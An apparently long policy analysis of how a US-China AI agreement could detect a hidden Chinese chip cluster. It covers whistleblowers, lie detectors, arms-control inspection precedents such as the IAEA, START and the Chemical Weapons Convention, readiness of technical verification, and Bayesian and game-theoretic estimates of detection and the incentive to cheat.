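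Missing researchers are much easier to notice in a small group than in a large one. Suppose that 10% of researchers drop out of public view each year for innocent reasons, such as joining a secretive company or having a child. In a group of 500, that would be about 50 people, and the number would usually vary by only about seven by chance. If a hidden project recruited 30 of the group, the total would rise to nearly 80, which a careful observer might notice. In a group of 20,000, about 2,000 would drop out each year, and the number would typically vary by more than 40, so 30 extra absences would not be noticeable.

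The 10% is invented, and the true rate probably changes from year to year, which would make even the smaller group harder to interpret. Silence is also less informative than it was in 1942, because many leading companies already keep their best work to themselves. The government could also leave recruits in their old jobs and have them work on the secret project part-time, while their employer continued to publish papers under their names.

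Watching people would work better if analysts knew how those people were connected to each other. Ten specialists in training very large models who all left Hangzhou in the same month would be more suspicious than 30 unrelated departures.

### Encouraging insiders to talk

Human sources include employees as well as spies. The parties to an agreement could invite employees to report violations and could question them directly. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources as highly feasible and think they could be in use within a year, much sooner than most technical methods. Baker and colleagues also see them as a check on the other methods, since tampering with a meter or falsifying a chip's serial number would involve people who could then report it.

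Scher suggests anonymous reporting channels, large rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The rewards are modelled on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A verifier would not collect a fine that could be used to pay a Chinese engineer, so the coalition would have to promise a fixed sum. Asylum may matter more than money, but it would help only people who could leave China with their families.

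Inspectors could interview researchers separately about their work and look for contradictions, without waiting for anyone to come forward. Scher proposes that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview, to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. In China, answering honestly in front of an official would be dangerous. Comparing the researchers' answers would still be useful, because 50 people who have to remember the same false story will make mistakes.

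These programmes depend on China's cooperation. Baker and colleagues recommend regular in-person meetings between employees and verifiers, so that a government can't easily cut off contact. The meetings could include the staff of declared data centres and companies. They would not include the staff of a secret site, although some of those staff would have former colleagues who took part.

### China's advantages in keeping a secret

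Foreign intelligence services have had serious trouble keeping informants in China. In 2017 *The New York Times* reported that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012. Former officials disagreed about whether a traitor or an insecure communication system was to blame. The CIA has since said it is rebuilding its network and has published videos in Mandarin inviting Chinese officials to make contact, but outsiders can't tell how well this has worked.

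Surveillance has made using informants harder. Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at the research organisation RAND, explains that software can search old camera footage for odd patterns in a person's movements, so China could catch an informant long after a meeting. Mulligan still expects human sources to become more valuable as AI fills electronic channels with false information. This may be right, but it would not necessarily make them easier to recruit.

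A Chinese employee who wanted to report a secret project would have little protection. Chinese law treats passing state secrets to foreigners as a serious crime, and the authorities offer cash rewards to people who report spies. In 2016 state television announced a death sentence for Huang Yu, a computer technician who had sold about 150,000 documents to a foreign intelligence service. The sentence would deter many people, but Huang had reportedly sold documents for nine years before the authorities caught him.

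China also has long experience of building in secret. From 1967 to 1984, some 60,000 soldiers dug Project 816, a plutonium plant, into a mountain near Chongqing. The government abandoned it unfinished, declassified it in 2002 and later opened it to tourists. The project predates mobile phones and cheap satellite images, so China might find it harder to repeat today. But building a hall for the cluster in the example would take much less work.

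### What works against secrecy in China

AI work in China is less isolated than the old nuclear programme was. Many of the best engineers work for companies that compete with each other and hire each other's staff, and some have leaked information. In July 2025 an anonymous writer who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu model accused the team of copying models from rivals, including Alibaba, but Huawei denied this. In 2024 someone published internal documents from I-Soon, a company that hacked foreign targets for Chinese security agencies. A secret programme might hire the same kind of contractor.

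Many Chinese researchers also have ties abroad. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, by some measures, are originally from China, and that many of them work in the United States. They have classmates and relatives in both countries. Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* describes Chinese AI as dependent on foreign partners and Western open-source software. These personal and professional ties give foreign intelligence services more people to approach and Chinese engineers more ways to leave. Mulligan adds that many people in AI have mixed feelings about their work, and that fear of losing control of the technology may motivate some of them more than money or patriotism.

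Beijing can reduce this exposure. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. A hidden project could also copy American precautions. After its contractor Edward Snowden leaked a huge number of files in 2013, the National Security Agency began monitoring its staff for unusual behaviour and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions, according to AI Frontiers.

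Government documents on AI funding could help outsiders learn what Chinese officials want to build, but a secret project would get its money from another budget. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a researcher named Hannas had collected such documents, which covered funding for unusual approaches modelled on the brain, among other things. Hannas also said that nobody knows China's exact spending.

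Most of the known leaks concern companies or contractors, not the most closely guarded military work. Epoch AI's central estimate of chip smuggling implies that outsiders have documented less than half of the trade, even though it involves foreign dealers and private profit. They would probably miss a larger share of a programme run by vetted officials inside China. Such a programme would be most exposed while it was taking chips and engineers from commercial companies. Once it had enough of both, far fewer people would need to know about it.

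### Lie detectors

Plan A relies partly on lie detectors, which aren't yet reliable. In the scenario, people are very confident by 2040 that there is no covert project, because of better lie detectors and ways of checking AI systems without revealing private data. A member of the AI Futures Project also lists open-source lie detectors, which anyone could examine, among the things that would leave the world better prepared for superintelligence. The team thinks a large hidden project would probably be discovered even without reliable lie detectors, but is less sure of this than it would be with them.

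Existing lie detectors are poor. A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions. All CIA and NSA staff have to take the test, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that it works for screening. In a 2003 example from the American National Research Council, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and a polygraph set to catch eight of them would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

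Reading intentions from a distance is no easier. Aftergood (2021) describes a 2008 report in which JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the American government, told the Pentagon that technology was far from solving the problem. The panel thought that cultural differences might be impossible to overcome without years of training, which would matter if foreigners were questioning Chinese officials.

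AI may be better at detecting lies. Mulligan cites a 2025 system that used facial movements, gaze and head position to tell liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy. It was tested in a laboratory on volunteers who had little to lose, and Mulligan expects worse results in the field.

Suppose that inspectors question 5,000 Chinese researchers and officials, 50 of whom know about a hidden cluster and lie about it. If the lie-detection system is right 98% of the time for both liars and truth-tellers, it flags 49 of the 50, along with 99 innocent people. Two-thirds of the people flagged would be innocent. But if there were no secret project, inspectors would expect only about 100 flags, give or take 10, so a total of 148 would be a strong sign that something was wrong, even if they couldn't tell who was lying.

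At 80% accuracy this advantage disappears. The system would flag 40 insiders and 990 innocent people, or 1,030 in all, compared with 1,000 if there were no project. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. Inspectors would also have to know the error rate for the people they were testing, and a government could train its insiders to beat the machine.

A reliable lie detector might be most useful on the few leaders who would have to approve diverting computing power, because a larger share of the people tested would be guilty. But those leaders could refuse the test, or ensure that the officials who take it know nothing about the diversion.

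Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing the technology because governments could abuse it. Such abuse could also help keep a project secret. China could test everyone involved every month and find a potential whistleblower before foreign inspectors could meet them.

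## Which inspection rules from arms control could be borrowed

An informant may give a verifier the address of a suspected data centre, but inspectors also need a right to go inside. Governments have negotiated such rights for nuclear material, missiles and chemical weapons, and some of those rules would work better for chips than they did for weapons. The right to visit any site in the country at short notice would help most with a hidden cluster. This right has existed for chemical weapons since 1997, but no government has ever used it.

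### Plutonium accounts and chip counts

The IAEA checks nuclear material with an account like the one described earlier for chips. The weak point of this method is measurement. A plant that separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel handles the plutonium as liquid and powder, some of which sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste, so the total is typically uncertain by about 1%. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate roughly 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a 1% error would be 80 kilograms.

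That is ten times the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, which is 8 kilograms. (For highly enriched uranium, the quantity is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235.) In 2003 Japan reported that the records at Tokai, an older plant, were 206 kilograms of plutonium short after 25 years. Officials later recalculated the gap as 59 kilograms, and nobody has shown that any plutonium was stolen.

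Chips can be counted individually, and each can carry a serial number, so inspectors could account for them more exactly than for the material in any plutonium plant. If inspectors found 999,990 chips in data halls that should hold a million, they would know that ten were missing and could identify which ten from the list of serial numbers.

Chips are harder to police than plutonium in other ways too. A radiation detector at a gate can catch plutonium on its way out, but not a chip. Few civilian organisations need separated plutonium, while thousands of Chinese companies have good reasons to own AI chips.

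Neutrons slowly change the impurities in a reactor's graphite, so scientists can also take samples years later and estimate how much plutonium the reactor ever made, often to within a few per cent. A chip factory has only paper and computer records of its past production, which its owner can alter. This difference would matter most at the start of an agreement, when inspectors need to know whether the baseline declaration is complete.

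IAEA inspectors also close containers with numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* treats these seals as the main precedent for inspecting hardware. They would suit chips in storage, but working chips need repairs. At the rate estimated earlier, one hands-on repair a year for every 16 chips, technicians looking after 1.8 million chips would break more than 300 seals a day.

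### A significant quantity for chips

The significant quantity sets how large a loss of nuclear material inspectors should be able to detect. It is the approximate amount from which the IAEA can't rule out someone making a bomb, and it allows for material lost during manufacture. People often wrongly describe it as the minimum needed for a bomb, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.

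Critics think the figures are far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the IAEA should divide its values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by about eight. That would make them about 1 kilogram and 3 kilograms.

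A threshold for chips would be at least as hard to agree on, and it would also go out of date. The physics of a bomb doesn't change, but the computation needed for a given AI capability has been falling. If it kept falling as fast as described earlier, a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 1,100 within two years. A treaty would need a rule for lowering the threshold automatically, because negotiators could not revise it fast enough.

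The IAEA also sets a deadline for noticing that nuclear material is missing, based on how quickly someone could turn it into a weapon. For unused plutonium, the deadline is one month. The equivalent for chips would be the length of a training run, so a verifier worried about a six-month run might want a count every three months. Counting chips would be too slow to stop someone from running a stolen model, which could start work within a day.

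### Checking buildings as well as stock

IAEA inspectors compare a nuclear plant with its drawings, including during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same in data centres. This should work well there, because a hall for the example's 84,000 chips is hard to overlook from inside the site.

They treat design checks only as a supplement to stronger methods. Inspectors can't compare a building with its drawings if they don't know the building exists. China also has many empty data centres, so it would have to hand over drawings of any building with enough power for a large cluster, whether or not it contained chips.

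After inspectors learned in 1991 how much Iraq had hidden, governments drew up the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA adopted in 1997. A country that accepts it in full must declare far more, including uranium mines, workshops that make centrifuge parts and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many of these places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at a nuclear site. They can also swab surfaces for uranium particles, which may remain for years after the equipment is gone.

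An AI agreement modelled on the nuclear Additional Protocol could require China to declare the factories that package chips and stack memory. Inspections at two hours' notice would be very useful at a declared data centre, since nobody could empty a large hall in that time. Wiping surfaces to collect traces of nuclear material has no AI equivalent, because servers leave no telltale dust.

These rules were never meant to apply in full to China, which had nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. China voluntarily offers some civilian plants for inspection. In China and the four other recognised nuclear powers, the IAEA draws conclusions only about material in "selected facilities", and the country can withdraw material from inspection, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. China brought an Additional Protocol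 into force in 2002, before any of the other four, but it is a narrow version that mostly covers China's nuclear dealings with countries without nuclear weapons. Under a chip agreement, China would therefore have to accept inspection rules at home that have so far applied in full only to other countries.

### Missile lists and factory gates

The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons, and each wanted to limit the other's. Under START I, signed in 1991, they exchanged lists of missiles, launchers and bases, updated the lists every six months and reported changes in between. Negotiators also assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, so inspectors who recognised a missile knew how many warheads to count without opening every one.

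The H100-equivalent could serve as a counting rule of this kind, but both sides can exploit a crude rule. New START, which replaced START I and expired in February 2026, counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although some could carry a dozen or more. Nvidia's H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100 by peak speed, but it has more memory. If MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents counted only speed, someone could keep 106 H20s outside a monitored facility. Together they would have about eight times the memory of 16 H100s, enough to run several copies of a large model.

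New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* offers this quota as a model for data centres, but 18 visits would be rather few. In the earlier example, where 3% of declared halls had chips missing, inspectors would have only a 42% chance of reaching at least one of those halls in a year. A 95% chance would require 100 visits, which would take more than five years.

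The best precedent for watching a chip factory is Votkinsk, a missile plant about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the SS-20 missile, but the plant still made the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's from outside. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant from 1988 until 2009. They checked every departing vehicle big enough to carry a missile, and later X-rayed some loads. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a plant in Utah.

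Inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore anything too small to hold a missile, but inspectors at a chip plant would have to check almost everything that left. A silicon wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100's, so even if only half of them worked, 84,000 working processors would need only 2,800 wafers. The wafers would fit in 112 standard carriers, which one lorry could take away. The same plant may also send out thousands of carriers of phone chips. An AI processor is several times larger than a phone's, so inspectors could tell the two apart, but only if China let them open or X-ray the carriers.

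*Verification methods for international AI agreements* also suggests using a plant's floor area, or its number of lithography machines (which print the circuits), to work out the most chips it could make. That limit would be very loose at SMIC because the same machines can also print phone processors. The permanent team of inspectors suggested earlier for the testing stage would learn far more than a team at the gate.

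### The right to inspect anywhere

Lists and checks at factory gates help only with chips that pass through known places. For other chips, the strongest precedent is Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. China and the United States both joined the convention in 1997. Any member can demand an inspection of "any facility or location" in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. That country may still protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, under an arrangement called managed access.

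The voting rule favours the accuser. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members (31 of 41) vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. A treaty between only the United States and China would have no neutral members to vote, so each country's right to an inspection would have to be automatic.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. As of July 2025, no country had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). OPCW staff can't start an investigation on their own authority, as the organisation reminded its members in October 2025 (OPCW, 2025). Instead of requesting challenge inspections, governments have agreed to special missions,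 for instance in Syria and Britain.

Countries have suspected violations without requesting inspections. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead.

Several features of the procedure probably put governments off. The accuser has to set out its concern and the information behind it, which could expose a spy. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish, and the council may consider making it pay some of the cost. The accused country can also demand an inspection in return. The same problems would arise with a secret data centre, especially if the evidence came from an engineer still living in China.

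An annual quota of inspections, like those in the missile treaties, might help. Under those treaties, each side made its permitted visits every year without accusing anyone, so inspections were routine. An AI agreement could give each side, say, ten short-notice visits a year to any site, with no reasons required. Either side could then use one of its visits to follow up an informant's tip without revealing the tip.

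Inspectors would also need entry arrangements and funding in place. The OPCW reported that 51 of its 193 members had not named an entry point for inspectors, and that 20 had given no usable information about visas. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million ($91 million), largely because the United States had not paid. The chips in the example's cluster would cost nearly 30 times the OPCW's full annual budget.

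### A suspected hall on a military site

If an AI agreement copied the chemical rules exactly, and the United States suspected that a hall on a Chinese army base held the 84,000 chips, the timetable would come from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The table starts when China learns which site the inspectors want to see, and gives the deadline for each step.

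| Hours after China learns of the site | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 | Inspectors land at an agreed airport |
| 24 | China starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | The two sides stop negotiating at the airport over the boundary of the site |
| 48 | Inspectors reach the boundary and start watching the exits themselves |
| 120 | China lets them in |
| 204 | The inspection ends, unless China agrees to extend it |

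The first notice must come at least 12 hours ahead. The other steps could happen before their deadlines, but a government with something to hide would use all the time allowed. For the first 24 hours nobody has to record what leaves the site, and for the next 24 the only record may be China's own.

The cluster would have 10,500 servers, each weighing about 130 kilograms. At 100 servers to a lorry, moving them would take 105 lorries, about as many as inspectors photographed leaving an Iraqi compound in 1991. If two people needed half an hour to disconnect and load each server, 440 people working in pairs could empty the hall in 24 hours. An army base could supply that many people, but they would all then know about the cluster. Taking only the boards that hold the chips would be quicker.

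The evacuation would leave traces. A satellite might photograph the lorries, unless the base had a tunnel to an exit that inspectors didn't know about. If foreign analysts had been measuring the site's heat or power use, they would also see a steady load of over 100 megawatts disappear soon after the notice. An accuser should therefore start watching the site closely before it requests an inspection.

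If China removed the servers from a data hall before an inspection, the transformers, cooling equipment and thousands of optical cables would still be there. Inspectors could prove only that somebody could run a large cluster in the hall, whereas chemical inspectors can use residue on a wall to prove what a room once contained. The visit would be worthwhile only if the agreement required China to declare such halls even when they were empty.

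Even if the servers were still there, managed access would let China remove papers, log off computers, cover sensitive equipment, including "computer or electronic systems", and limit inspectors to a random selection of buildings or rooms. Covering computers makes sense when inspectors are looking for nerve gas, but here they would need to see the computers themselves.

An AI agreement would have to protect the data on the computers while letting inspectors see the hardware. China could switch off the screens and disconnect the storage, then let inspectors choose racks at random and look at the chips inside. If a tenth of the racks in a hall of command computers contained AI chips, opening 29 would give a 95% chance of finding some. Inspectors would learn what kind of hardware the army uses, which it would certainly dislike, but they would see no data.

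*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends avoiding the problem by keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment. That would help with declared military clusters, but a government hiding a cluster would have good reason to ignore the advice.

China might also refuse entry altogether. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a serious violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal a violation in itself. But an innocent army base might refuse too. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 20% chance that the hall contains the cluster, that China would refuse entry 90% of the time if it did, and that it would refuse 60% of the time if it didn't. After a refusal, the chance that the cluster is there is:

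(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

If good protection for secrets reduced innocent refusals to 10%, the answer would rise to 69%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a benefit of managed access. An innocent country can accept an inspection more easily, so a refusal becomes much more suspicious.

A gentler approach is to ask for an explanation first. The Chemical Weapons Convention encourages this and gives the accused country ten days to reply. Baker and colleagues also suggest starting with questions, followed by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of declared clusters. This works well for a discrepancy in the accounts, but if the suspicion is of a hidden hall, ten days of questions would give China far longer to empty it than the inspection timetable does.

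### What China has accepted and refused

China has admitted foreign inspectors many times. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has carried out several hundred routine inspections there, mostly at chemical plants. Under a 1997 agreement with Russia and three Central Asian countries, China also accepts visits to military units near their shared borders. It has never joined a treaty that opens its missile bases or nuclear weapons plants to foreigners.

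China's objections have usually been to inspections based on an accusation. When it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, it warned other countries not to abuse challenge inspections at the expense of security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. During negotiations on a nuclear test ban in 1996, it insisted on making inspections harder to approve. The resulting treaty, which is still not in force, requires 30 of 51 council members to vote for an inspection, whereas a chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. China would probably want data centre inspections to require a similar vote of approval.

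China has reason to be wary of inspections. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before China agreed to a search in Saudi Arabia with American experts present. The inspectors found none of the chemicals, and the United States refused to apologise.

Inspections can also be used for spying. In 1999 American newspapers revealed that the United States had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. A list of data centres could double as a list of targets, although Baker and colleagues note that a similar risk did not stop Washington and Moscow from telling each other where their nuclear bases were.

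The United States has the same worries about its own sites. The American law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security. If the United States kept a similar power in an AI agreement, China would surely demand it too, and would use it to refuse inspections of army bases.

In its public proposals on AI, China stresses national sovereignty and a leading role for the United Nations, and doesn't offer to let foreign inspectors into data centres. In a July 2026 newsletter article, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the Chinese state is good at building infrastructure and directing companies, but poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work.

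### What could be ready, and when

Technical checks could spare both countries some of these intrusions. Two long studies of such checks came out in July 2025, one by Baker and colleagues and one by Harack and colleagues. The first describes six largely separate "layers" of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The other three use security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use.

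In outline, a network tap would record the data passing between chips and produce a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. China would keep the data and hand over only the code. Later, inspectors would pick a few moments at random, and China would supply the data for those moments to a small data centre built and guarded by both countries. Computers there would check that the data matched the code, rerun that part of the work and report only whether it obeyed the rules, so neither country would see the other's secrets.

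The table gives the two studies' views on how soon such methods could be ready.

| Method | Readiness as of July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how well they would work |
| Security features on existing chips | Available on some leading chips, but attackers could probably break them |
| Network taps and sensors | Perhaps only months of focused work, according to Harack and colleagues; Baker and colleagues see unsolved research problems |
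| New security features on chips | Several years, because new chips would have to replace old ones |
| A full system for checking rules on data-centre computing | Not possible yet; possible after five years of serious effort, according to Harack and colleagues |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports expert estimates for the hardware that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The more optimistic figures may understate the work of installing it. Baker and colleagues think precise checks might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and fitting millions of them. One device per rack would be cheaper but would leave more room for cheating.

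Most of this technology would also fail to detect the cluster in the example, since nobody would fit taps and sensors to chips in a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating government will choose whichever route is least likely to expose it, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part.

One technical method that could work on hidden chips is to build them, or the servers around them, to stop working without a regularly renewed licence. But manufacturers would have to add this lock at the factory, and China's existing chips don't have it. For those chips, the remaining methods in Baker and colleagues' framework are records of who has held each chip, backed by inspections, and the three methods that rely on people. They rate inspections for hidden clusters as a supplement too, because inspectors first need other evidence of where to look.

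### What still has to be taken on trust

Supporters of Plan A hope for verification so thorough that neither government needs to trust the other. Friedman argues that this is impossible because each side would still have to trust the other's baseline declaration and its promise not to use inspections for spying, as well as the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes.

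The objection applies most strongly to the baseline declaration, because 84,000 chips that were never declared would not set off any of the technical alarms. Plan A aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power. Even if it succeeded, missing 1% of China's estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents would leave 28,000 uncovered, a third of the example's cluster.

This argument is weaker against verification in general. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, the American secretary of state, who told senators in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". He was defending the INF Treaty, whose overlapping checks he thought were good enough. Inspectors don't have to be beyond suspicion if each side can send its own, and a monitoring device requires less trust if both sides have examined it. An agreement can work with only partial trust, as long as a lie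 in one place is likely to cause a visible problem in another.

Friedman also doubts the schedule. Plan A allows about three years to go from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement, but by Plan A's own assessment, core work on physical inspections and large-scale monitoring either hasn't started or is behind. The five years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues describe have therefore barely begun.

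Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as advance notice of certain activities, limited visits to declared civilian clusters, and concessions that either side could take back. China might accept these terms, since it already allows routine visits to civilian chemical and nuclear plants. Visits to declared clusters would give inspectors practice and might reveal that chips were missing from a commercial data centre. They would not give inspectors access to army bases, so finding a cluster there would still depend on satellites, spies and informants.

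## Judging whether a diversion is under way and whether it would pay

In most years, the satellite analysts, spies and inspectors looking for a hidden cluster would find nothing. That could mean China has no such cluster, or that it has hidden one well. A verifier can weigh the two explanations with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives.

### What two quiet years would mean

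Suppose a verifier initially thinks there is a 20% chance (the prior) that China has a hidden project. The verifier has five sources of evidence: chip records, satellites, electricity data, inspections and informants. Each has a 30% chance per year of exposing a project if one exists, and we assume for now that none raises false alarms. All these numbers are invented.

The calculation is easiest with whole countries. Imagine 1,000 countries in China's position, 200 of which have a hidden project. Each method has a 70% chance of missing a real project in a given year. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all five miss it for two years is 0.7 multiplied by itself ten times:

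0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%

About 6 of the 200 projects would still be secret. Outsiders would also have found nothing in the 800 innocent countries, so the chance that a quiet country has a project is:

6 ÷ (6 + 800) ≈ 0.7%

Bayes' rule is the same calculation written with probabilities. It multiplies the prior for each explanation by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true, then works out each one's share of the total:

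(0.2 × 0.028) ÷ (0.2 × 0.028 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.7%

The 30% is on the high side. Five such methods would together have an 83% chance of exposing a project in its first year, but the weapons programmes described earlier stayed hidden for about six years on average. If all the methods combined had only a one-in-six chance of exposing a project each year, finding nothing for two years would lower the estimate from 20% to about 15%.

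Webster remarked that a government with a covert programme would hide the evidence. In the extreme case, a real project would be certain to leave no trace. Finding nothing would then be equally likely with or without a project, so the estimate would stay at 20%.

### When every method fails for the same reason

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a single deception defeats all five methods. Of the 200 hidden projects, 60 would escape for that reason, and about 4 of the other 140 would escape by luck. The chance that a quiet country has a project is then:

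64 ÷ (64 + 800) ≈ 7%

That is ten times the earlier answer, and watching for longer would barely reduce it. After ten years, the projects that had escaped detection by luck would have been found, but the 60 protected by the deception would remain hidden, and 60 out of 860 is still 7%. Adding five more methods with the same weakness wouldn't help either. Cutting the chance of a shared failure from 30% to 10% would lower the two-year figure to 3%.

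The table shows how the result after two quiet years depends on the prior.

| Prior | If the methods fail independently | With a 30% chance that all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 50% | 3% | 24% |

A single diversion could escape several checks at once. If the army had put undeclared Huawei chips in an old tunnel before an agreement began, the chip accounts would balance, satellite images would show no construction, and random visits to declared halls would find nothing wrong.

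Methods can also depend on each other for leads. Analysts often use a document or a social media post to choose which places to photograph, and inspectors use photographs to choose which places to visit. If the first lead never appears, all of these methods may fail.

Informants can also fail together. Mulligan points out that software designed to predict crime could also predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate. A Chinese security service that used such software well might catch several informants in the same month.

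The verifier should therefore look for any single deception that could falsify all its evidence. Nvidia's sales records, images from a foreign satellite and testimony from an engineer who has left China work well together because no single Chinese official could tamper with all three.

Two years without signs of a hidden project are also weak evidence against one that began last month. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. Each further year without signs of hidden chips would then add to the evidence that none were hidden at the start. If Huawei could still divert new chips, a new project could start at any time, so the earlier years would provide less reassurance.

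### How false alarms change the estimate

Real methods also raise alarms when nothing is wrong. Suppose each of the five has a 30% chance of raising an alarm in a year if there is a project and a 10% chance if there isn't. Even an innocent China would then set off at least one alarm in 41% of years. Starting again from a 20% prior, and assuming that the methods are independent, the estimate after one year would be:

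| Methods that raise an alarm | Chance of a hidden project |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 5 | 98% |

If only one of the five methods raises an alarm, the estimate stays close to the original 20%, because the four negative results almost cancel it out. A government that heard only about the alarm would greatly overestimate the chance of a diversion. If no method raises an alarm, the estimate falls, but not to the 4% it would reach if the methods never raised false alarms.

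If a spy's tip about a building leads satellite analysts to look at it and call it suspicious, the two alarms may share an error and so provide little more evidence than one.

### When cheating would pay

The chance of discovery also affects whether China would start a project at all. Let G be what its government gains from a project that stays secret, L what it loses if outsiders discover the project, and p the chance of discovery. On average, cheating gains:

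(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is positive when p is less than G ÷ (G + L). If the loss is three times the gain, the threshold is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. If the loss equals the gain, the threshold is 50%.

Here p is the chance of discovery before the project achieves its goal, so slow projects are much easier to deter. For p to reach 25%, outsiders would need a 44% chance of discovery per year if the project takes six months, just under 6% if it takes five years, and 3% if it takes ten.

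The project might also fail even if it stayed secret. If an undiscovered project had only a 50% chance of working, the threshold would fall from 25% to 14%.

Negotiators can affect both G and L. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing possible agreements by how much each would improve the first defector's chance of winning the race. An agreement that greatly reduced the risk of catastrophe would also be more stable, because a country that broke it would lose that protection.

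In a follow-up to its scenario, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* post discusses whether the United States and China should ban extremely powerful AI weapons. A ban would make such weapons more valuable to a country that built them in secret, but without one the two countries might race to build them openly.

### An agreement that gets harder to keep

An economist at Texas A&M University, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower. The model gives each country a score for every outcome:

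| Outcome for the country | Score |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| It advances in secret and the other doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

If one country discovers in time that the other is cheating, it restarts its own programme and both race. Cheating therefore gains 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 if it stays secret and loses 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 if it doesn't. The threshold is:

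0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5) ≈ 32%

A 32% chance of discovery would be enough to deter a government that reasoned this way. A government that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of escaping discovery, and reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, neither country would pay for even twice as much, because that would cost each of them more than the agreement was worth to it.

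The agreement also becomes harder to keep as the pause goes on. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a paused leader. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret effort that began a year into it would need only 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would need 5.7. The verifier therefore has less time to notice and needs more monitoring to keep the same 32% chance of doing so. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the countries are willing to pay. Halving its cost would move that point to 31.8 months, while a two-month delay in restarting would move it to 10.9.

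These dates depend on scores that Gan chose for illustration, and on the assumption that overtaking a paused leader is decisive even if the lead is temporary. The only drawback of monitoring that the model includes is its expense. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) discusses the risk that monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance could also reveal enough to threaten a country's security. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control is rare.

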